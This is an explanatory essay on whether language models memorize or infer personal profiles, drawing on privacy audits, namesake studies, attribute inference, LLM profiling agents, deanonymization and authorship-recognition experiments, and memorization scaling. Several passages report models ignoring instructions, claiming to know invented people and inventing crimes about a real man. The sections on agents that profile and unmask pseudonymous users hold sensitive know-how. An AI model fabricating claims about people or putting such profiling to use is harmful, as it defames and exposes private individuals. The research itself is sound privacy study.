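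GPT-4o did worst on the facts that set one person apart from others with similar names. It got none of 47 heights right, no father's or sibling's name in 18 attempts, and one mother's name in ten. The facts in Oda Krellin's profile (her town, job, employer and illness) are all of this kind. GPT-4o also got only two occupations right among the 30 participants who tested theirs, although 25 of them reported that it could be found online.

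There is little evidence on the most sensitive details. Respondents to a separate survey of 155 people worried most about their phone number, home and medical conditions, but fewer than 3% of the audit's participants chose to test a phone number or a medical condition. Participants considered only 4% of the outputs a privacy violation, yet 72% wanted to be able to have models erase or correct personal data about them.

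The 83% figure for famous people's dates of birth also needs caution. Staufer and Morehouse treat it as a sign of memorization because a guess would match a full date less than once in 35,000 attempts, but the prompts supplied the first two digits. Their results also list zero recall for dates of birth in all eight models, which would mean that the models found none of the true dates. That is hard to reconcile with high precision. The rule for matching answers may explain the discrepancy, because it accepts a value if its numerical representation is similar enough to that of the true one, and different dates can have very similar representations.

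### What the name gives away

A model can often guess a person's likely sex and language from their name, then use the language to guess their citizenship and even their eye colour. It can therefore be right about many people without having read anything about them. The same problem arises with email addresses that a model could construct from the prompt, except that here the clues come from what names generally indicate about people, not from the letters in them.

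The fair comparison is the accuracy of the best guess from the name alone. For $N$ people, it is

$$b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{v} P(v \mid \text{name}_i)$$

For each person, this takes the most common value among people with that kind of name, and $b$ is how often such guesses would be right. Suppose an audit covers 100 people, 60 with typically Finnish names and 40 with typically Portuguese names. Say that 50% of the Finnish group have blue eyes and 30% brown, while 10% of the Portuguese group have blue eyes and 75% brown (all these figures are invented). The two ways of guessing would do as follows:

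| Method | Correct, Finnish names | Correct, Portuguese names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brown" for everyone | 18 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 48% |
| Best guess from the name | 30 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 60% |

If guessing "brown" for everyone were right 48% of the time and guessing from the person's name were right 60% of the time, a model that was right 72% of the time would beat the first method by 24 points but the second by only 12. In the test of eye colour, which had 54 participants, guessing from the name would then get about 32 answers right, with a standard deviation of about 4. GPT-4o got 39 right, which would be a little under two standard deviations higher. That is suggestive but not strong evidence that it does better than guessing from the name.

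Staufer and Morehouse did not calculate such a best guess, but they did check whether GPT-4o did well only on the most common trait, as it would if it named brown eyes for everybody. Accuracy remained fairly high for less common traits such as blue eyes, and they argue that naive guessing can't easily explain this. However, guessing from names can produce the same pattern. In the invented example, 34 people have blue eyes, and the guess from the name is right for 30 of them, or 88%. The check therefore rules out that GPT-4o gave everyone the same answer, but not that it guessed from names. Staufer and Morehouse call this analysis exploratory, since some traits rest on a single participant, and concede that they can't fully exclude an effect of name cues.

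Two of their other results suggest that such cues matter a great deal. GPT-4o was right 50.3% of the time for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, compared with 28.4% for those who thought it did not. Accuracy was no higher for people with rare names (45.6%) than for those with common names (50.0%). If GPT-4o had been recalling text about individuals, rare names should have helped, because fewer people share them.

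The two-letter hints are another source of correct answers. For text values, LMP2 builds its random beginnings from a consonant and a vowel or from two vowels, so "bl", "br" and "gr" appear only when a participant's true answer starts with them. A blue-eyed participant's audit contains five prompts that end in "bl" and none that end in "br". GPT-4o could still answer "brown" by correcting a beginning such as "bo", but the design favours the true answer, for rare eye colours as much as for common ones.

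LMP2 compares each answer with what GPT-4o gives for an unnamed "Person", but this comparison has little influence on the ranking. An answer's frequency makes up 95% of its score, and its probability minus that for the unnamed person makes up the other 5%. In a check on a smaller model, Staufer and Morehouse varied the number of random beginnings from 0 to 50, and the results barely changed. They kept the true beginning in every version, so the check can't show how much the results depended on it.

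GPT-4o was right about 60.8% of the details that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% of the rest, which is the best evidence that it was doing more than guessing. But the features differ in how often they are online and how easy they are to guess. A person's sex, for instance, is easy to guess, and 87% of the answers about it concerned people who reported that it was online. Comparing accuracy within one feature would avoid this problem. Most participants' occupations were online, but GPT-4o got almost all of them wrong, which doesn't support the idea that it had learned about these people from the web.

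### When two people share a name

Wrong answers are also evidence, since they can show whose facts a model has attached to a name. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, studied this in October 2026 using the commercial models GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared names with 995 public figures. In a typical text, the only detail was that the person had joined a community choir. They asked the models for the person's occupation, age, country and gender, told them to rely on the text alone, and offered "cannot determine" as an answer.

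They also used control names, which the LMP2 study lacks. For each public figure, the controls were a name with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed by a single edit, and an unrelated invented name from the same region. If a model were answering from the name's general associations, its answers for the controls should be much like those for the original.

GPT-5.6 Luna gave the public figure's occupation in 17.0% of cases, their age group in 14.9% and their country in 6.8%. It never gave these answers for invented names or for names that shared only a first name or surname with the public figure, so it was applying what it had learned about the public figure to someone else. For example, it classified a woman called Sheryl Crow as an entertainer when the text said only that she liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden. Of the 359 answers, 354 were true of the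 famous namesake, so checking those against a reference work would not have shown that the model had the wrong person.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered "cannot determine" for occupation, age and country every time. However, all three models often inferred gender from the name, against their instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna answered "cannot determine" in only about 68% of cases.

This kind of merging happens only when the text leaves out a detail. When the text stated a different occupation or country, no model replaced it with the famous person's. A one-sentence reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure also eliminated GPT-5.6 Luna's errors. Without the reminder, the mix-up could affect decisions. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated job applicants with little on record 0.28 points higher for leadership, on a ten-point scale, if they shared a famous person's name. GPT-5.6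 Luna's rating rose by 0.22 points, but the effect was too uncertain to confirm in the data Wang and Song had held back.

Oda Krellin has no famous namesake, as far as anyone knows, and Wang and Song did not test pairs of private people who share a name. They did find that models sometimes answer that they know people who don't exist. When given only a name and told not to guess, GPT-5.6 Luna answered that it knew of a specific person for 14.5% of the invented names, Gemini 3.8 Flash for 19.9%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 5.1%. So if a model answers that it knows who Oda Krellin is, that alone is weak evidence that her name occurred in its training text.

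Adding context, as in "Jane Doe from Stuttgart", might separate two people with the same name, but Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (*Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, 2026) point out that it can also push a model toward stereotypes. An auditor who adds "from Tarnwick" to learn more about Oda would have to check whether the extra answers are about her or would fit any resident of a small rowing town.

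Control names can skew a comparison if the tokenizer splits them differently from real names. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) found that only 4,052 of nearly half a million first names are a single token in all 12 tokenizers they studied. "Emily" may be one token, for example, while "Emilee" is two. Even among names matched for frequency, length and demographic associations, the models' internal responses differed systematically between whole and split names. This could affect WikiMem's look-alikes, because scrambling "Jane" into "Enaj" probably changes how the tokenizer splits the name. Part of a WikiMem score may then reflect the unfamiliar spelling rather than anything the model has learned about Jane.

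### True details in a false story

The most serious errors mix true facts about a person with invented ones. In March 2025, noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb, it answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The crimes and the sentence were invented, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town.

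noyb argued that this broke the EU rule that personal data must be accurate, and asked the authority to make OpenAI remove the false output and adjust its model. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had begun to search the web for people whom users asked about, and it no longer repeated the story. noyb warned that the false information might nevertheless remain in the model.

The Holmen case is ambiguous evidence of a profile. The model could have guessed each of the true details, since a Norwegian name narrows down the possible towns and a story about a family needs some number of children, but it would rarely guess all of them correctly. If it had learned them, it had associated several facts with the name of a man who was not a public figure, which is more than GPT-4o did for most participants in the LMP2 study. A single answer can't show which happened, so an auditor would need to ask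 the same question many times, with control names of similar origin, and check whether the correct details recurred only for Holmen.

### One page or many

Staufer and colleagues stress that a correct answer looks the same whether a model memorized a record, inferred the detail from clues, combined indirect identifiers from its training text or relied on general statistics. So even many correct answers would not show that a model had connected separate documents, because one page may have contained all the details.

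The choice of people makes it hard to tell whether a model combined details from separate pages. The well-known people in the WikiMem test have extensive Wikipedia articles, which usually give the subject's occupation, birthplace and nationality in the first lines, so a model that got all three right could have learned them from one page. The participants in the LMP2 study reported whether a detail was online, but they couldn't know how many pages contained it, which other details appeared with it, or whether OpenAI had trained on any of those pages.

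Staufer's test included Pythia, whose training text is public, so an auditor could search that text for documents that contain both a person's name and the detail in question. The auditor could then check whether Pythia still ranks the true value first for people with no such document. Staufer did not do this, and only OpenAI could do it for GPT-4o.

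## Inferring facts about the author of a text

An audit starts with a name and looks for facts about the person, whereas someone who has found an unsigned post wants to know who wrote it, or at least what kind of person did. A language model can help even if its training text never mentioned the author, because the clues are in the prompt. A correct answer may therefore show only that the model can interpret the post. In the experiments with coded cities, a correct answer revealed something about the model's parameters because the clues were in the training data.

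### How small clues add up

Suppose greywren61, the forum account that Oda Krellin uses, publishes a third post:

> Slipway like glass at half five this morning and the cox still had us carry the eight down. Then straight in for month end, because nobody gets paid until I press the button.

The post doesn't mention a sport, country or job, but a model can make a good guess at all three. "Half five" for 5:30 is British or Irish usage. An eight is a racing boat, and a cox steers it. Someone who presses a button at the end of the month so that others get paid probably works in payroll. A model learns all this from text by and about other people, so its training data need not include anything about Oda.

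Bayes' rule shows how much such a clue is worth. If $A$ is an attribute, such as working in payroll, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{not } A \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid A)}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{not } A)}$$

The first factor on the right comes from the base rate. The second is how many times more likely someone with the attribute is to write the text than someone without it. Suppose 1 adult in 500 works in payroll, and payroll workers are 300 times as likely as others to write a sentence like the last one in the post (both figures are invented). The odds that the author works in payroll then rise from 1:499 to 300:499, a probability of about 38%. A model's general knowledge of who writes what has the same effect as the second factor, though the model doesn't carry out this calculation step by step.

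Clues from several posts can together identify an author. The earlier complaint about the slipway left 40 rowers in Tarnwick, including Oda, as possible authors. Suppose somebody also infers that the author works in payroll, and finds the page that introduces Oda as payroll manager of Pellmore Pumps. The expected number of payroll workers among the other 39 rowers is about 0.08, so the probability that Oda is the author rises to roughly $1/(1+0.08)$, or 93%. The account's post about lupus then becomes information about her health. To reach this conclusion, somebody had to combine the forum posts, the newsletter and the company page.

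### Reddit comments and eight attributes

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first large test of such inference. They took 520 randomly chosen public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016, and spent about 112 hours labelling each user's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth wherever they could. They kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of and asked nine models for three guesses at each attribute.

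GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), followed by relationship status (91.5%), location (86.2%), age (78.3%), occupation (71.6%), education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). The researchers estimate it was 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than human labellers. The labellers also had more information, since they could see which subreddit a comment came from and use a search engine for hard cases.

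These figures measure agreement with careful readers of the same comments. No Reddit user confirmed a label, and the test excluded attributes that the readers could not work out. Some labels also required little inference. Staab and colleagues put about a quarter of them (311 of the original 1,184) in the easiest of five difficulty classes, where the comments often state the attribute directly.

To test how much GPT-4's accuracy depended on direct statements, the researchers ran the comments through a commercial anonymization tool that blanked out places, people, organizations, dates, ages and numbers. Accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, which is still high for text without place names. Across the five attributes that the tool covered, accuracy fell by 41 points on the easiest labels and by 8 on the hardest. The 8-point drop is weak evidence, because the percentages match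 a change from 9 to 8 correct answers out of 13. But the smaller effect on harder labels also holds for the middle difficulty levels, which makes sense because the tool can't blank out dialect or habits. In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 names Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

The models could in principle have recalled the comments from training, but Staab and colleagues checked for this and found no memorization apart from a few common web addresses and quotations. The clues also don't have to be the person's own words. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) inferred traits of 891 Australian Facebook users from the advertisements Facebook had shown them.

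### Agents that collect the material themselves

Staab and colleagues supplied the comments themselves, but newer systems collect them automatically. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) describe AutoProfiler, in which four language model agents divide the work of planning, collecting posts, extracting attributes and resolving contradictions. They applied it to 250 active Reddit users with an average of 857 posts and comments each, and it produced about 86 attributes per user. Two researchers checked a random sample of 1,000 attributes against the posts. The two researchers accepted every attribute that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, which made up 98% of the sample.

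That check has the same weakness as the earlier labels, since the users did not confirm any of the details, so Du and colleagues also tested the system on 300 invented profiles with known answers. GPT-4 got 73.9% of occupations right with the method of Staab and colleagues, and 95.4% as part of AutoProfiler.

Fewer than 5% of the Reddit users had posted an explicit identifier such as a name. More than half of the attributes were sensitive details such as illnesses or family troubles, and the users who revealed the most of these tended to reveal the least identifying information. To test whether the other attributes could still identify someone, the researchers took the ten users with the most identifying attributes and filtered LinkedIn profiles by what the system had inferred. This left fewer than five profiles for each user, and for one user, filtering by location, occupation, education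 and gender left a single profile. Inferred attributes can therefore be enough to identify someone, but one success among ten hand-picked users is too little evidence to estimate how often this would happen.

In *Profiling for Pennies*, an agent instead started with a person's name and their employer or university, then searched the web for everything it could find about them. Thirty first authors of computer science papers consented to be profiled. The most accurate version, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found an average of 96 facts per person, 93% of them correct, for less than $3. Human experts found 15 facts per person, all correct, in slightly less time. In a second trial, 30 volunteers from varied occupations checked the results themselves. A version built on GPT-4.1 found 68 facts per person in six minutes, and 92% were correct.

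For one volunteer, the agent used dated posts about cafés and restaurants in two cities to work out the volunteer's weekly journey between them, where the family home was and a likely income bracket. The volunteer confirmed all of this, and no single source had contained it.

The researchers also asked five models for facts about the 30 authors with web search switched off. Three models refused most of the requests, so little can be concluded from their results. One of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the best score of the five, at 7%. GPT-4o usually answered, giving three or four facts per person, and DeepSeek V3 always answered, but none of their facts were correct. With search switched on, 71% of GPT-4o's facts were correct. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the comparison covers only 30 people. But published scientists are easier to learn about than a payroll manager, so the agent's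 profiles almost certainly came from pages it had just retrieved.

### Matching accounts to people

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models can identify the person behind a pseudonymous account. So they could check the answers, they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and usernames, and gave an agent with web search a summary of what remained. The agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and the wrong one in 25, costing $1 to $4 per user. They also tested it on 33 scientists whose partly redacted interviews Anthropic had published. By the researchers' own judgement, it identified nine correctly and two incorrectly.

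When an agent searches the open web, it is unclear how much the search engine contributed to the result. Lermen and colleagues therefore also ran a closed test, in which models had to find the Hacker News accounts of 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 candidates. At 99% precision, meaning that 99% of its answers were right, the method found the accounts of 45.1% of the users. An older technique, which researchers once used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%.

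People who had posted more were much easier to match. In a test on film forums, the researchers separated each user's comments on a general forum from their comments on specialist ones, then tried to match the two sets. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

In these closed tests everyone had a match among the candidates, whereas someone who searches for Oda Krellin's account can't know whether she has one. Let $\pi$ be the share of people who do have a match, $T$ the share of those for whom the method gives the right account, and $F$ the share for whom it gives a wrong one. Let $W$ be the share of people without a match for whom it gives an answer anyway. Then

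$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi F + (1-\pi) W}$$

With invented values of $T = 0.5$, $F = 0.02$ and $W = 0.01$, precision is 96% if everyone has a match and 33% if one person in 100 does. An attacker can restore precision by accepting only the most confident answers, but this lowers recall. Lermen and colleagues calculate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find about 9% of those people at 90% precision. They also warn that people who advertise their LinkedIn profile are probably easier to find than people who want to stay hidden.

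### Where the joining happens

In all of these tests, the material that identified a person was in the prompt or in the agent's search results. The tests show that anyone with a few dollars can have a model connect scattered public text about a person on request, but not that the model had already made those connections during training. Lermen and colleagues can't rule out that memory helped, since most models' training text probably includes Hacker News and Reddit. They point out that letting the models reason for longer improved the matching, which memory alone would not explain.

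In the formula for clues, training on a particular person would start to matter when the attribute is that person's identity. A model can estimate the second factor for "works in payroll" from what it has learned about payroll workers in general, but for "is Oda Krellin" it needs text by or about Oda. If that text is in neither the prompt nor a search result, it must have come from training.

Du and colleagues report a mild case. They masked names and places in the posts of well-known people with verified Twitter accounts, ran AutoProfiler on the posts, and gave GPT-4 the inferred attributes. When told that the person was a public figure and allowed to use what it had learned in training, GPT-4 named the right person 92% of the time. This task is fairly easy, since many articles describe a famous singer's life. The stronger case is a model that names the author of a text it has never seen,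 without being given a description or a search tool.

### Journalists who tested their own drafts

Next-word training can capture an individual's way of writing. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models from scratch, each on the books of a different author. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by the others. But a model trained on one author has a much easier task than a general model, which has to distinguish millions of writers.

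*I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (April 2026), by the journalist Kelsey Piper, describes how a general model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified her from unpublished drafts, including a film review, a kind of writing she had never published. The model needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel but only 125 words of a political column, according to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words of unpublished* (2026). She used a private chat with memory switched off. ChatGPT also identified her from the film review, but it and Gemini usually guessed other writers. The columnist Megan McArdle had a similar result with 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel, according to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026).

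Piper and McArdle are prominent journalists who have published a great deal. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) called himself one of the most minor internet personalities, but the same model reliably named him too. Some of his test texts were blog posts he had published months earlier, which the model might have seen in training. However, the LessWrong copy also mentions another kind of text, his personal instructions for Claude, from which he had removed his location and the most revealing preferences.

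Single trials in a chat application leave room for doubt, because the application may pass details of the account to the model. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, saw this happen in an early run, when Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written.

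### Fifteen thousand unpublished reviews

On December 1, 2026, Desai and colleagues published the first large test of whether general models recognize authors. They gave each model one text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, tools, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. In all but a few runs, the researchers sent the texts directly to the models rather than through a chat application.

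Their largest collection was 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. Neither the reviews nor the names attached to them were ever public. One of the study's researchers had been a programme chair of the conference, and he alone handled the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the one model with downloadable weights, for 5%. Picking a name at random from the 3,342 would be right about 0.03% of the time. However, the conference had published a list of most of its reviewers. If the models saw it in training, they had fewer candidates to consider.

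The researchers also collected public texts that had appeared after September 22, 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of Reddit comments and Opus 5.5 for 17%. How often a model succeeded depended heavily on how much the author had written or how widely people read them, as the results for Fable 5.2 show:

| Text and author | Author named correctly |
|---|---|
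| Reddit comment, author inactive in that subreddit over the past year | 2% |
| Reddit comment, 1 to 50 posts there | 13% |
| Reddit comment, more than 500 posts there | 69% |
| Story, author without a profile on the book site Goodreads | 4% |
| Story, author with 1,000 to 10,000 reader ratings | 50% |
| Story, author with more than 10,000 reader ratings | 100% |

The model's own ratings of how familiar a name was predicted its success even better. Desai and colleagues gave the models only names or usernames and asked them to rate their familiarity with each from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the conference reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. This fits a link learned in training, because a model that relied only on clues in the text would not be expected to do better on people whose names it recognizes.

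Fable 5.2's stated confidence also helps users tell which answers to trust. When it put its confidence at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. It gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, but for only 14 when the researchers sent the comments to the model directly.

### Style or subject matter

A model can identify an author from a text's topic as well as its wording. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 recent papers on language processing. Given only five keywords and asked to name two researchers in the field, Opus 5.5 named an author of 12% of the papers. It did so for 53% with the title and abstract, and for 76% with the full text. Much of its success therefore came from knowing which researchers work on which topics. Citations of an author's own work also help. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of public journal reviews that cited the reviewer's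 own work and 17% of the others, but only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation.

Wording mattered more in unpublished reviews than in Reddit comments or papers. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the content. On 398 reviews that six people contributed from their own files, accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15% for both models tested. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments and only from 35% to 31% on papers. Rewriting can also blur details of content, so these drops are an upper estimate of style's contribution. The split between style and content matters less for the question of profiles, because a model must have learned something about a particular person to name them from either one.

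The models can also use this knowledge to imitate an author. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a subreddit for each of 565 accounts, had it write two comments in that person's style, and then asked the same model who had written each comment. It named the intended person from at least one imitation for 45% of the 166 accounts that it had rated as familiar and had recognized from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it neither knew nor recognized. No human judged the imitations, and a model may easily recognize its own caricature of a writer. Even so, for some accounts a username and subreddit were enough for the model to retrieve something specific about the person's style or topics.

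### What training must have joined

These experiments come closest, of those done on real people so far, to showing that training builds a profile of an individual. No single training document could contain the answer, because the reviews were private and the comments were new. The model had to generalize from other texts by the same person, and its success rose steeply with the number of posts, which suggests that it draws on many of them. For the conference reviewers, it also had to apply what it had learned to a different kind of text, since it could have learned about them only from signed papers, web pages and similar sources.

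The result agrees with the experiments on coded cities and fictional characters' preferences, where models learned a pattern about a labelled subject from many examples. A Reddit username or a byline is such a label. The result is harder to reconcile with the reversal curse, because a name usually comes before the author's text, and here the model has to infer the name from the text. Written reasoning may help, because a model can think of a candidate and then check whether the text fits. With more reasoning, Fable 5.2's accuracy on 19 accounts it knew only slightly rose from 8% to 44%, while it named about 90% of very familiar accounts at every setting. Desai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

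Desai and colleagues did not test whether training links two identities of one person, such as a byline and a nickname. On Reddit, the models returned the username the person already posts under, and they might have learned that account's habits without learning who runs it.

Oda Krellin's account has three posts, so a model without web access would almost certainly fail to recognize her. If she had also written a rowing blog under her own name for ten years, somebody could paste in her unsigned post about lupus and might get her name back. The model would know her name from training and learn about the illness from the post.

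## Model size, repetition and prominence

Claude Fable 5.2 recognized people who had written a great deal far more often than people who had written little. Model size and the amount of text about a person also affect whether a model can repeat a passage about them or recall a fact. Both effects are easiest to measure when the model only has to copy, because researchers can compare its output with the original.

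### The first measured curve

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage from its training text and counted the passage as extractable if the model's most probable continuation matched the rest exactly. Because a random sample of web text contains very few passages that appear hundreds of times, they chose about 500,000 passages, with equal numbers from each band of repetition, up to about 900 copies.

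Extraction rose with the logarithm of model size, of the number of copies and of the length of the prompt. On such a curve, each tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points. For model size it added 19 points, and the fit was almost perfect. The model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the passages, so for a model with $N$ billion parameters the line is approximately

$$E(N) \approx 40 + 19\,\log_{10}\frac{N}{1.3}$$

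The line gives 21% for the smallest model and 53% for the largest, rising about 6 points with each doubling in model size. It would pass 100% at about 1.9 trillion parameters, so it has to flatten somewhere, but we can't tell where from models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Prompt length mattered as much as size. The largest model completed 33% of the passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. The researchers ran the same prompts on GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of text, to find out how many passages a model could guess. A GPT-2 model of similar size to the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and common phrases.

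These percentages describe a sample full of repeated text. When the researchers drew passages at random and gave the models prompts of 950 tokens, the smallest model completed 4% of the passages and the largest, which was 48 times its size, completed 7%. That is a gain of a little under 2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The random sample is a better guide to Oda Krellin's staff page, which hardly anyone will have copied. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the fairly small models they tested rarely memorize text that appears only once.

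### Contact details in six sizes of Pythia

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran a similar test on personal information. They searched the Pile with automatic detection rules, checked 1,750 of the hits by hand and kept 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). They then prompted Pythia models of six sizes with up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. The smallest model reproduced 2.7% of the 483 exactly and the largest 13.6%. Their percentages for each type correspond to these counts:

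| Parameters | Email addresses (of 214) | IP addresses (of 127) | Phone numbers (of 142) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 410 million | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 billion | 27 | 10 | 3 |
| 1.4 billion | 35 | 15 | 3 |
| 2.8 billion | 42 | 18 | 2 |
| 6.9 billion | 42 | 18 | 6 |

Email and IP addresses account for nearly all the growth, which stopped at 2.8 billion parameters. Phone numbers show no clear trend, though six hits are too few to conclude much. The rise for email addresses may partly reflect better guessing, since the text before an address often includes its owner's name and employer. Subramani and colleagues did not run the prompts on a model that had never seen the addresses. Better guessing may also explain part of the rise with model size that Shao and colleagues found when they prompted with email headers.

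Characteristics of a model other than its size also matter. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models reproduced more personal information in total after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning increased that total most in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, more than in the 1-billion and 8-billion versions.

### Larger collections and fewer copies

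Developers usually enlarge the training text along with the model, which works against the effect of model size. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, compared 20 open models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. The memorized share rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, but families differed by up to 100 times. StarCoder, which learned only from program code, memorized nearly 10%, while the first generation of OLMo memorized the smallest share. The third generation of OLMo, trained on about 6 trillion tokens, memorized a smaller share than the second generation at the same model sizes, but about the same total number of passages.

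If a company triples its training text and the memorized share falls from 3% to 1%, the chance that its model has memorized Oda's staff page falls by two thirds. The number of memorized passages does not change, and the number of people they mention may not change either. Prose also makes up a larger share of what larger models memorize. In the Pythia family, ordinary prose was 5.5% of what the 1-billion-parameter model had memorized and 8.6% for the 12-billion-parameter model. Most of the rest was code and other structured text.

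Carlini and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between GPT-Neo and OPT, a family of Meta models trained on a deduplicated collection that overlaps with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million parameters. The researchers could not tell whether the careful data preparation or the slightly different mix of text was responsible.

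They also compared models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on the same web text with and without duplicates. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original collection, removing repeated strings cut the memorized share from 3.6% to 1.2%. It did not help with passages that had more than about 100 copies, probably because slightly different versions survived. Deduplication also doesn't remove separate pages about the same person. A politician's home town may appear in thousands of articles that no filter would treat as copies. The experiments with invented biographies suggest that models learn a fact better from such varied wording than from exact repetition.

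### Three mentions and ten thousand

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of each trivia question. For a question about Dante's birthplace, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. That is a gain of roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase in documents.

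Questions about obscure facts do not appear to be inherently harder, since people who could read the relevant background text did best on them. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but barely changed on those that had few, because the first model had already gotten most of those wrong.

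Suppose three pages name Oda Krellin: the rowing newsletter, the company page and a list of donors to a lifeboat station. Each contains a different fact, so the model can learn where she lives from only one document and what she does from only one other. Suppose also that 10,000 articles name a government minister, Perrin Astlow, and her constituency. On BLOOM's curve, the model would name the constituency more than half the time. Each of Oda's facts appears in fewer documents than the number at which accuracy is 25%, and that figure includes lucky guesses at trivia questions, which nobody could make about her. The comparison slightly understates the model's chance of learning her job, because the company page states it outright, while only a third of the counted documents that Kandpal and colleagues sampled contained enough to answer the question.

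When fewer than five documents mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer, the number of documents about the subject did not predict accuracy. If a single local newspaper article mentioned that Astlow has asthma, the 10,000 other articles about her would apparently do little to teach the model that fact. This is weak evidence against linking in the models of that period, because a model that freely joined facts across documents should have gained from reading more about the person. Repetition could also explain why well-known people scored higher in the WikiMem audit, since each fact about them appears on many pages.

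Larger models do better on rare facts, but the improvement is slow. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend to estimate the model size needed to do well on such questions, and their paper gives a quadrillion parameters in one place and more than a quintillion in another. Both figures are so far beyond the model sizes tested that they mainly show how slowly accuracy rose with size.

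*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested the slope on later models over a wider range of sizes, putting 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy again rose with the logarithm of size, and newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size. Some questions asked for a computer scientist's field and one real paper, system, workplace or co-author. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer these for researchers with 10 to 50 citations. Such researchers sign their work and are cited by others, so a model has far more text to learn from about them than about Oda.

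Lack of space is probably not the main obstacle. Estimates that Li cites put the capacity of a model at 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A birth date within the past 80 years takes about 15 bits, since $\log_2(80 \times 365) \approx 14.8$. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would have room for

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}}{15} \approx 130 \text{ billion}$$

birth dates, if it stored nothing else. Training does not fill the space that way. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rare facts, explain that a fact seen once changes the parameters only briefly and later text easily overwrites the change. A generic guess also often reduces the error nearly as well. After "Oda Krellin works as", a model loses little by favouring common jobs.

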